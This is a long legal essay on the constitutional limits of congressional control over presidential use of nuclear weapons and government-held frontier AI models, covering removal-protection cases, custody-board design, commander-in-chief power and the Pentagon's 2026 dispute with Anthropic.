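Supporters of the first-use bills start from Congress's constitutional powers to declare war, raise armies and make rules for them. They argue that if Congress may decide whether the country has nuclear weapons at all, it may take the smaller step of deciding when the president can use them. They also cite *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about American ships suspected of trading with France. The Supreme Court held that a naval seizure was unlawful because it went beyond what Congress had authorized, though the president might have been able to order it if Congress had said nothing.

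Opponents reply that choosing a weapon is part of commanding a battle. Mulligan (2017), in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, a legal memorandum for Congress, quotes one opponent who compared such a law to a statute ordering the president to move a unit from one hill to another. Opponents can also point out that the early cases limited which ships the Navy could seize but did not restrict its choice of weapons.

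The Senate debated the question in 1972, when William Fulbright proposed an amendment requiring Congress's approval for any nuclear strike except in response to a nuclear attack or an irrevocable launch. Jacob Javits agreed that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal but doubted that it could tell the president how to use one it had already supplied. The amendment lost by 68 votes to 10, though some senators opposed it for reasons unrelated to the Constitution.

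No court has settled the matter. Mulligan found no case in which a court struck down an act of Congress for intruding on the president's power to conduct military operations, but judges usually avoid such disputes. Congress's claim is strongest when a first strike would start a war, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare one. The president's claim improves once Congress has authorized the fighting, and it is stronger still if an enemy has attacked the United States with conventional weapons. The Markey bill would restrict him in all three situations. Writing the restriction as a spending ban rather than a direct prohibition may not protect it, because Congress cannot use its control of appropriations to take away a power that belongs to the president alone.

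Requiring a cabinet member's consent is harder to reconcile with unitary executive theory than requiring a vote of Congress, because Congress has its own war powers while the secretary of defense is the president's subordinate. A law that let the secretary block a nuclear order would put a subordinate above the commander in chief, and Mulligan notes that even a duty to consult might raise this objection.

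War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* argues that legislation would accomplish little. It reasons that in peacetime the chain of command would probably push back anyway, so strict limits would matter only in the rare case that advisers could not dissuade a determined but irrational president. It also doubts that presidents would obey, citing Eisenhower, who let allied forces take practical control of weapons despite the law. But the Markey bill would give a hesitant officer firmer grounds to refuse. Today, officers who receive a launch order would have to judge within minutes whether the strike was necessary and proportionate. Under the bill, they could ask whether Congress had authorized it, which is much easier to answer.

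### How much time is there?

The practical objection to a second consent is that there would be no time to get it. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that. Detecting the attack and transmitting an order would take up part of that time, so the president might have less than 10 minutes to decide. DeRosa and Nicolas (2019), in *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, trace the emphasis on speed and a single decision maker to the Cold War fear of sudden annihilation, and they think the change in the threat since then is a reason to reexamine the procedure.

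The objection is strong for retaliation, and participants in the congressional debate largely accept it. Even then, the president need not always hurry, because submarines would probably survive an attack and could strike back later, and because a warning may be false, as several were during the Cold War. But requiring a second person's consent during those 10 minutes could leave the country unable to respond if that person were dead or out of reach.

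The objection is weak for a planned first strike because the president chooses when to launch it. More than two weeks passed between Trump's threats against Iran and his assurance, long enough for Congress to debate and vote.

The difficult case lies between them. Suppose the president learns that an enemy is fueling nuclear missiles and will probably launch them within hours. A public vote in Congress on striking first could provoke the launch, but the president could reach the vice president or the secretary of defense on a secure line. Requiring consent might also make American threats less believable to allies who count on the United States to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional invasion overwhelms them. These are reasons to match the form of consent to the time available, with Congress deciding when there are days and a designated official deciding when there are only hours.

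The same distinction applies to a secured AI system. Using it to stop an intrusion into the power grid resembles retaliation, while using it to start a cyber campaign that officials have prepared for months resembles a planned first strike and can wait for a second consent. The president alone should not decide whether a situation is urgent. Congress could require other officials to confirm that an attack had occurred, as the Markey bill would.

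Consent to an automated counterattack has to come when officials approve the standing instructions. Eisenhower's delegations suggest there would be time for it, since officials spent about two years writing them, even though a commander might have had to act on them within minutes. Such instructions should also expire, so that an exception for urgent defense does not become the normal way of using the system.

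## Can Congress still protect custodians from being fired?

Requiring a second person's consent achieves little if the president can fire whoever refuses. For ninety years, Congress could prevent this by giving a decision to a commission whose members the president could remove only for stated reasons, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court took away most of that option in *Trump v. Slaughter*, but it let the Federal Reserve keep its protection in *Trump v. Cook* the same day. A law protecting the custodian of an AI system from being fired would have to be valid under *Slaughter* or qualify for something like the exception in *Cook*.

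### From a postmaster to a consumer bureau

The modern law began with *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss certain postmasters. Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his back pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled against him, reasoning that a president who must see that the laws are carried out has to be able to remove people for whom he can no longer be responsible. The statute gave the Senate a share in removals but did not limit the reasons for them, so lawyers still argue over whether Taft's broad language covers a law that only limits the reasons.

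In 1935 the Supreme Court seemed to say that Congress could protect some officials from being fired by the president. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without giving any of the reasons the statute required. Humphrey died, and his executor sued. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the justices ruled unanimously for the estate. They called the commission's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that it exercised no part of the executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

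The Court later doubted the reasoning but kept the result. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it upheld protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, because the protection did not unduly interfere with the president's work. It also conceded that it would now consider the FTC's powers at least partly executive. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), it struck down a double layer of protection, in which officials who were themselves protected could remove others only for cause. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

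By then, the Congressional Research Service explains, the Court recognized only two exceptions to removal at will, one for expert commissions without substantial executive power and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Several designs for AI custody were therefore doubtful even before 2026. A lone vault director with real authority and a guaranteed term would have resembled the director in *Seila Law*. A protected board that could dismiss its chief custodian only for cause would have had the double layer of protection.

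### The removals of 2025

Donald Trump tested what was left of *Humphrey's* as soon as he returned to office. He fired dozens of officials who had statutory protection from removal, and members of at least eight agencies sued. Two of the boards whose members he fired did work closely related to the custody of dangerous capabilities.

Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to check whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to act. The board's statute gave them fixed terms but did not expressly limit the reasons for dismissal. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May a federal judge ruled that Congress had protected them by implication, because members the president could fire at will could hardly oversee his agencies.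 In July an appeals court let the dismissals take effect while the case continued. A board like this one would be well suited to examine whether an agency was using an AI model to watch Americans.

That June, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work. The statute gave Hanson the usual for-cause protection, and he objected that Trump had given no cause. *Slaughter* has since undermined the legal basis for that objection.

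### What the Court decided in *Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018. The lower courts followed *Humphrey's* and ruled for her. The Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case, then ruled for him, 6 to 3.

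Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, built on Taft's reasoning in *Myers*. He argued that officials who help the president have no power of their own and exercise only the president's. If they could use that power against the president's wishes, he would be sharing it with them, so he must be able to dismiss them for any reason. Roberts also found support in the First Congress. He read *Humphrey's* as covering only agencies that exercise no executive power, and overruled whatever else remained of it.

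This made the definition of executive power decisive. Roberts did not fully define it, but he reasoned that the FTC's work qualifies because the agency writes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses and decides cases against them in its own hearings, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. In his words, an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties." He rejected the idea that a power can be only partly executive, so an agency can no longer defend its removal protection by showing that it has only a little executive power.

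Slaughter's lawyers pointed out that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's* for generations. Roberts answered that no branch can acquire another's power by exercising it for a long time. In 1983, the Court had struck down statutes that let Congress cancel agency decisions, despite their long use. He also thought Slaughter's test, which would uphold any reasonable restriction, set no limit. Under it, he wrote, Congress could take over the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department.

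A footnote about remedies may matter as much to a custodian as the main holding. When the Court has found a removal restriction unconstitutional, it has usually struck down the restriction and left the agency otherwise intact. Suppose Congress gave a board exclusive control of the government's most capable AI models because it trusted the board's independence. If a court then struck down the removal protection, the board would keep the models, but the president would control the board and, through it, the capability that the law had gathered in one place.

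Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried about this effect across the whole government. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents could not direct them, but now presidents can. Gorsuch gave the example of a company out of favor with the White House, which might escape one agency only to face a new rule from a second and a prosecution under a third's regulations. Congress would struggle to take these powers back, because a president could veto the attempt and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants the Court to enforce stricter limits on what Congress may delegate. That would further complicate AI legislation, because a statute that told a board to control "dangerous" models and let the board decide which those were is the kind of open-ended delegation he wants courts to reject.

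Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Her first example of work that Congress and presidents had chosen to keep at a distance from partisan politics was managing nuclear energy. She argued that accountability to the president is one constitutional value among several, including stability and impartiality, and that elected officials are better placed than judges to balance them. Presidents had other ways to influence a commission, such as naming its chair and shaping its budget, and they could still fire a commissioner for neglecting duties.

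She also explained why the other safeguards in these statutes depend on job protection. A law can reserve seats for both parties, but a president who may fire at will can remove every member of the other party, as Trump did at the FTC. He can also cut long terms short. An AI board with balanced membership and staggered terms would have little independence if the president could fire inconvenient members.

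### The dispute over 1789

The majority relied heavily on the First Congress's debate over the secretary of foreign affairs. The draft bill described the secretary as someone "to be removable by the President." James Madison's side at first defended those words, then had them deleted because they feared Congress would appear to be granting a power the president already had. The final law instead specified who would keep the department's records whenever the president removed the secretary. Congress used the same approach for the War and Treasury Departments.

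Roberts concluded that the First Congress had recognized removal as part of the executive power, and that Congress can no more limit removal than it can limit pardons. Sotomayor replied that the House had been arguing about whether the president needed the Senate's consent to remove an officer. No version of the bill it debated would have forbidden Congress to limit the causes for removal.

Sotomayor's strongest support comes from Saikrishna Prakash, a leading academic defender of presidential removal power. Roberts cited a 2023 article in which Prakash and Aditya Bamzai argued that the 1789 laws implicitly endorsed that power. But Sotomayor quoted Prakash's 2006 study of the debate, which concluded that the First Congress had not endorsed the view that Congress lacked authority to modify it. Roberts answered that whether the president has the power and whether Congress can modify it are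 the same question, because Congress cannot modify a power that comes from the Constitution. That inference is possible, but it is Roberts's own, and the House did not vote on it.

The two sides also disagree about the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to manage the national debt. Its five members included the vice president and the chief justice, and the president could fire neither from his main job. Roberts thought the president could still have removed them from the commission. If he is right, the proposals to make the vice president a second decision-maker on nuclear weapons have a perhaps unforeseen weakness, because a president might be able to take away the vice president's role in the launch procedure.

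Jane Manners and Lev Menand argue that lawyers of the founding period understood a fixed term of years to rule out earlier dismissal. Sotomayor cited their work to argue that three commissioners who settled the states' war debts were independent, since the law kept them in office until a set date. She also noted that an 1820 law gave certain officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, and that "but" would be odd if officials with fixed terms were already removable at pleasure. Roberts replied that the law on the debt commissioners did not purport to limit removal.

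Historians have also criticized *Myers*. Andrea Katz and Noah Rosenblum wrote in 2023 that most contemporary scholars consider Taft's account of 1789 in that case tendentious and inaccurate. Caleb Nelson's criticism may be more awkward for the majority, because he once clerked for Justice Clarence Thomas and is an originalist, someone who thinks judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning. In a 2025 essay, Nelson argued that the text and history are far more ambiguous than the Court had suggested, and that Congress's power to pass "necessary and proper" laws gives it wide authority over how the executive branch is organized.

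Defenders of the decision also argue more broadly from historical practice. In their 2008 history *The Unitary Executive*, Steven Calabresi and Christopher Yoo argued that presidents since Washington had consistently claimed control of removals and never accepted Congress's attempts to restrict it. Sotomayor found the record since the 1880s much less consistent, because successive presidents signed laws with for-cause protection and hardly any objected.

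The dissent has the better argument about what the First Congress decided. But the majority's case does not depend on that question alone. Someone who agrees that officials exercise only the president's power would reach the same result without any debate in 1789. Lower courts must follow the majority either way, so the history will matter most where *Slaughter* did not settle the law.

### What *Slaughter* left open

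Roberts said that the Court was not ruling on every office. Congress can charter bodies that have no executive power, and he named the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University as examples. Congress can also create independent agencies to assist with its own functions.

He set aside specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. Such a court could hear disputes over access to an AI model. But the majority had just treated hearings inside an agency as executive, and the dissent asked why these judges should be treated differently.

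Congress may have its best remaining chance of protecting custodians if they are inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not explicitly address such officers in *Slaughter*, and that it had twice, almost a century apart, let Congress restrict their removal. If the Secretary of Energy appointed a chief custodian of model weights and could dismiss her only for cause, the custodian would have just one layer of protection, because the president could fire the secretary at will. A president who wanted to remove the custodian would have to find a secretary willing to state a cause, and the custodian could challenge that cause in court.

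This design has two weaknesses. The older exception covered inferior officers without policymaking authority, and a custodian who decides which agencies may use a frontier model makes policy. Roberts also wrote that subordinates who exercise the president's power "are subject to removal by him," which could mean that the president may bypass the secretary and fire the custodian himself. The protection would be safest for a custodian with narrow, technical duties.

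Civil service law would normally protect the engineers and guards below her. *Slaughter* did not decide whether that protection is constitutional, but presidents can already reduce it by classifying jobs as policy-related. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that adds tens of thousands of positions to that category.

### What the Court decided in *Cook*

Lisa Cook sits on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, whose seven members serve 14-year terms unless the president removes them "for cause." In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency accused her of mortgage fraud, alleging that she had described homes in Michigan and Georgia as her principal residence two weeks apart in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump demanded her resignation on social media and fired her by letter five days later. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. A district judge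 kept her in office while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

The Court refused, 5 to 4. Summaries of the decision differ on what it settled. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) called the ruling narrow and said it was based on Trump's failure to let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reported that the Court had held the governors' protection constitutional.

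Both accounts are accurate, because the opinion did two things. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on a narrow ground. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, relied on cases from 1901 and 1903 to hold that an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer before dismissal. A social media post did not meet that requirement. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, though a written exchange would have been enough. Trump may try again to remove her if he follows those steps, and the Court did not decide whether the accusation was true or would justify her removal.

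But Thomas argued in dissent that the protection was unconstitutional in any case. Roberts replied that the governors' protection is consistent with the Constitution, and in a footnote he described the Court as "upholding the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve as currently structured." Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that leaving the question open could have caused economic turmoil. A future litigant could try to discount these passages, since the case was at a preliminary stage and the government had not challenged the protection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the majority should not have discussed the subject. Still, five justices agreed to the statement, and lower courts are very unlikely to disregard it.

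The opinion also gave for-cause protection more force than the government wanted. Government lawyers had argued that no court could review the president's reasons, and that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would count as cause. Cook wanted cause limited mainly to misconduct or poor performance in office. Under Roberts's middle position, judges should consider how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, and ask whether the president has found real unfitness or simply wants a "more congenial" replacement.

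A court may also keep a governor in her job while the case continues. This could be the most valuable part of the ruling for a custodian of AI weights. Slaughter waited 15 months between her dismissal and the final decision. A compliant replacement could authorize copies of a model within a few hours, and reinstating the original custodian would not bring those copies back.

### Could an AI custodian claim a similar tradition?

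The Federal Reserve's exception depends on the history of two earlier banks. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Private stockholders chose the First Bank's directors and 20 of the Second Bank's 25. Alexander Hamilton wanted the First Bank under private direction because he thought that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. The Court concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politics.

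Justices on opposite sides of the removal question have doubted that the Federal Reserve differs much from other independent agencies. The Court raised the possibility of an exception for it in *Seila Law* and relied on the early banks again in a May 2025 order that let Trump remove a member of the National Labor Relations Board. Kagan dissented from that order, and Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) quoted her view that the Federal Reserve's independence "rests on the same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of other agencies. Thomas wrote in *Cook* that the early banks had no governmental power, whereas the Board of Governors writes rules for commercial banks and can fine them up to $1 million a day. He and Kagan would draw opposite conclusions, but either view makes the exception look like a special arrangement for one institution.

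An AI custodian would have a much weaker historical claim. The early bodies that Sotomayor described as partly independent nearly all dealt with money: the banks, the debt commissions, the mint and the comptroller who reviewed government accounts. The founding-era precedent for weapons is the War Department, and Congress left its secretary removable by the president in 1789. The Atomic Energy Commission, the obvious precedent for custody of a dangerous technology, dates from 1946. That is probably too late to help an AI board, since a practice that began in 1887 could not save the FTC commissioners' protection from removal.

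A custodian could have a stronger case for protection if it copied the banks' structure. Frontier models already belong to private companies, so Congress might charter a developer-owned corporation to hold the weights and let the government appoint only a minority of its directors. This corporation would resemble the Second Bank more closely than the Federal Reserve does. Hamilton's reason for independence would also apply, since developers will hesitate to hand over their models if they suspect that a president will pass them to a rival. But the Court treated private ownership as one part of a long history, and nothing in *Cook* suggests that it would grant a second exception based on structure alone. Roberts warned that the first exception may not cover new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Company control would also bring back the danger of custodians who serve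 their own interests.

### Sorting the powers of an AI custody board

An AI custodian that cannot rely on history has to show that it exercises no executive power. Congress might, for example, create a five-member board with staggered terms and the FTC's old protection against removal. The board would store the weights of the most capable models, decide who may use them, inspect the laboratories that train them and fine companies that break its security rules.

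The fines are plainly an exercise of executive power because they enforce a statute against private companies. The FTC's power to impose and seek penalties was part of the reason its commissioners lost their protection from being fired.

Whether Congress can protect inspectors from being fired depends on what they can do with their findings. Roberts counted the FTC's investigations among its executive functions, but he considered them together with its enforcement powers. He also repeated an older distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that only help Congress to legislate. Inspectors who could force their way into a laboratory and order changes would be executive officials. A body that visited laboratories by agreement and reported to Congress would have a reasonable claim to protection, though someone else would have to act on its reports.

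The board would make two kinds of decisions about access. When it licenses a university or company to use a model, it decides what a private party may do, which is ordinary regulation. When the National Security Agency asks to run the model against a foreign network, the board decides how one of the president's own agencies may do its work, which is arguably a greater intrusion on his control than fining a company. A detailed statute would help only a little. If Congress banned domestic surveillance and left the board to decide which requests broke the ban, the board would be interpreting a law in order to carry it out, which the Court calls the essence of executing the law.

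Storage is the hardest function to classify. A board that only keeps files in a vault issues no rules and brings no cases. The three powers that Roberts relied on in *Slaughter* all act on private parties, and storage does not. Thomas's dissent in *Cook* offers some unexpected support for protecting such a board. He thought the First Bank had no sovereign power, and he quoted Hamilton's defense that its rules would "only concern the disposition of its own property." A chartered body that owned the weights and only stored them could make the same argument.

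The reply is that acting against private parties is enough to make a power executive but may not be necessary. Soldiers who guard an ammunition depot regulate no one, yet few people would deny that they are doing executive work. Roberts said he was not defining the limits of executive power, so *Slaughter* is weak evidence that a power must be used against private parties to be executive. A custodian who can refuse access to a national-security asset also does more than store it, because the president then needs her cooperation to use it. The majority quoted Hamilton's warning against making the president depend on the "control and co-operation of others."

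The reply is persuasive when the custodian has discretion. It is weaker when she must release the weights on any order that meets conditions set by statute, such as a named official's signature and notice to a congressional committee. Her job would then be close to clerical. A president could still object that she was enforcing the conditions against him, but a judge could check whether the order met them without asking whether her judgment was better than his.

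Combining the four functions would weaken the board's position. The surviving part of *Humphrey's* covers only an agency that exercises no executive power, so if the members can fine companies, they could lose their protection for everything else they do, including guarding the vault. Congress would do better to give fines, licenses and compulsory inspections to a department the president controls, and leave the protected body with storage and reports. Even then, the protection is most likely to survive for a custodian with the least freedom to refuse.

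## How far would the commander-in-chief power reach a secured AI system?

Congress can by statute forbid certain uses of an AI system and tell its custodian to refuse certain orders. A president who wants to use the system anyway may argue that the Constitution makes him commander in chief and that Congress cannot tell him how to command. Courts have seldom accepted this argument when a statute prohibited the president's action, but they have also seldom had to rule on an actual military operation. In February 2026 the Trump administration made a version of this argument against Anthropic.

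### The clause and Congress's powers

Article II makes the president "Commander in Chief" of the country's army and navy, and also of state militias while they are in federal service. It does not list what a commander in chief may do. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 69 that the president would have supreme command of the forces as "first General and admiral." He noted that the British king could also declare war and raise and regulate armies, powers the Constitution gives to Congress.

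Congress could use several of its powers on a secured AI system. It raises the armed forces and makes rules for their "Government and Regulation," so it can decide what soldiers may do with a model. Under the Property Clause in Article IV, it makes rules for federal property, which would include any model weights the government owned. Nobody may spend federal money that Congress has not appropriated, and a frontier model needs computers, electricity and engineers every day it runs. But Congress cannot use its control of funding to take away a preclusive power, so its authority still depends on whether the president has such a power over the system.

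### Jackson's three categories

The usual test comes from the Korean War. In April 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that troops needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Lawyers rely less on the Court's main opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had said about them:

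1. **Authorized.** Congress has approved the act, expressly or by implication. The president has his own power plus all that Congress can delegate, and he nearly always wins.
2. **Silence.** Congress has neither approved nor forbidden the act. The president must rely on his own power, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may have authority too.
3. **Forbidden.** The president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. His power is at its "lowest ebb," and he can win only if it is preclusive.

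Jackson thought the steel seizure was forbidden because Congress had set other procedures for such cases, some of them in the original Defense Production Act. He wrote that the president's military title did not make him "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants." A company could quote that line against a president who sent soldiers to collect its model weights. It could add that Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

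Presidents sometimes win in court even when Congress has forbidden what they did. Trump won in *Slaughter* because the Court considered removal a preclusive power, meaning one that Congress cannot restrict. The dispute over AI is therefore about whether commanding a model is more like removing an official or more like seizing a steel mill, which the Court did not allow in *Youngstown*.

### Wartime presidents and statutes

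The Court has twice held that a statute bound the executive in the middle of a conflict. In *Little v. Barreme*, the 1804 case already cited in the nuclear debate, the Navy had seized a ship sailing from a French port, although Congress had authorized seizing only ships sailing to one. The Court made Captain George Little pay damages even though he had followed instructions from John Adams's navy secretary. This matters to a custodian because it means that a president's order does not make a subordinate's illegal act legal. Modern doctrines of official immunity make a damages award much less likely.

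The other case is *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). George W. Bush had set up military commissions to try suspected terrorists, and Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, challenged them. The Court ruled 5 to 3 that they violated the Uniform Code of Military Justice. It added that a president may not disregard limits that Congress has placed on him through a proper use of its own war powers. A few months later, Congress authorized a new version of the commissions at Bush's request, giving him much of what he wanted.

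One of those cases was about captures at sea and the other was about trials, and the Constitution expressly gives Congress powers over both. Neither concerned how to fight, so a president's lawyers would argue that choosing a cyber weapon during a battle is different.

Executive branch lawyers have made similar claims before. On September 25, 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, advised that no statute could limit the president's decisions about how much force to use against terrorists, or "the method, timing, and nature of the response." In August 2002 it argued that Congress could not apply its ban on torture to interrogations of enemy fighters that the president had ordered, and in March 2003 it gave the Pentagon similar advice. Jack Goldsmith, who led the office in 2003 and 2004, withdrew the interrogation opinions, and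 the Bush administration disowned the broadest claims days before it left office. But most of this advice was secret while agencies relied on it. A custodian might receive a similar opinion along with an order.

David Barron and Martin Lederman, two law professors who had worked in that office, tested its claims against history in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008). They found that Congress had regulated the conduct of war since the 1790s, including where forces could go and how they treated prisoners. Presidents complained about these laws or read them narrowly, but before the Korean War they almost never claimed a right to disobey them.

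An episode from 1940 closely resembles the problem of AI custody. Congress had barred the transfer of American warships unless the Navy's top officer first certified that the country's defense did not require them. Franklin Roosevelt wanted to give Britain fifty old destroyers in exchange for bases. His attorney general, Robert Jackson, who later wrote the three categories, thought it constitutionally questionable to make the commander in chief wait for a subordinate's approval. But he advised Roosevelt on how to satisfy the statute instead of ignoring it, and Admiral Harold Stark signed the certificate. Because Roosevelt could remove Stark from his post, needing Stark's consent did little to constrain him.

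Congress went further in 1867, during its struggle with Andrew Johnson over the defeated South. It required him to send all army orders through General Ulysses Grant and forbade him to remove Grant without the Senate's consent. Johnson protested but signed the law because it was part of the army's funding bill, and Congress repealed it three years later. The law came closer than any other American statute to creating an insulated military custodian.

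Barron and Lederman's account does not help an independent custodian. They accept one preclusive power, meaning one that Congress cannot override, and call it superintendence. Under it, Congress may not give final command of the armed forces to anyone the president does not control. On their view, Congress could forbid the military to use a model for surveillance, but a law that let an independent official approve or reject each military use would be much harder to defend.

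*Slaughter* also weakens their evidence in a way they could not have foreseen. The Court refused to let a long line of statutes settle what the Constitution means, and it could treat statutes about war the same way, although the war statutes are about a century older than for-cause protection.

Saikrishna Prakash goes further than Barron and Lederman. In *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause* (2023), he argues that "commander in chief" was a common military title in the eighteenth century, that many officers held it at once, and that they often took orders from others. George Washington took instructions from the Continental Congress. Prakash had earlier argued that Congress may regulate military operations in detail. He also defends the president's power to remove officials. Together, his views would let a president fire a custodian for any reason but not order her successor to break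 a statute.

### Who owns the model

*Youngstown* protects a model that a private company owns and holds. The president would need a statute to take it, and under the Fifth Amendment the government would have to pay for it. The company can also refuse to sell, and it can sue when officials punish it for what it says.

Once the company signs a contract, its terms and federal purchasing law decide most questions. The president may demand different terms or buy elsewhere, but he cannot command the supplier as he commands soldiers.

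If the government owns the weights, the president directs the people who hold them unless a statute says otherwise. Government ownership also gives Congress more power, because the Property Clause then applies. But it removes some constitutional protections. Anthropic won a case, described below, by relying on its freedom of speech and its right to fair procedure. A federal custodian who objected to an order as part of her job could not rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that it does not protect what public employees say in carrying out their official duties.

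The president's commander-in-chief claim also depends on which department holds the system. The clause covers the armed forces, so the claim is weaker over weights in a civilian laboratory than over a copy the Army already uses. The history of the atomic bombs doesn't settle how much weaker, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president order their delivery to the armed forces, and nobody tested whether he could have taken them without that statutory authority.

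### The Pentagon and Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27, 2026, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those exclusions in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

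That fall, during talks on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

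At a February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He was treating the company as both essential to national security and a danger to it. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms two days later. On February 27 Trump posted that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He forbade military contractors to do any business with it, but said it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

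On March 3 he formalized the designation under two statutes, so the case split between two courts. Anthropic went to court in California to challenge the designation under a 2010 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The other statute, a 2018 law, refers to "any person" and sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

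Anthropic won the early round in California, where Lin blocked the government's measures in late March. The government appealed on April 2 (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026). On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the same question had come up in Lin's earlier ruling.

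In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it fair procedure and gone beyond the 2010 statute. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority and noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The 2018 designation was still in force, and in early September a senior Pentagon official said the company remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

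In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent, so a supplier can be a risk because it restricts what its product will do. He also disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive. In the passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints, he pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company rejected a contract term.

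Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable is certain to count as a risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, stresses this warning.

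On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

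### Does operational control belong to the commander in chief?

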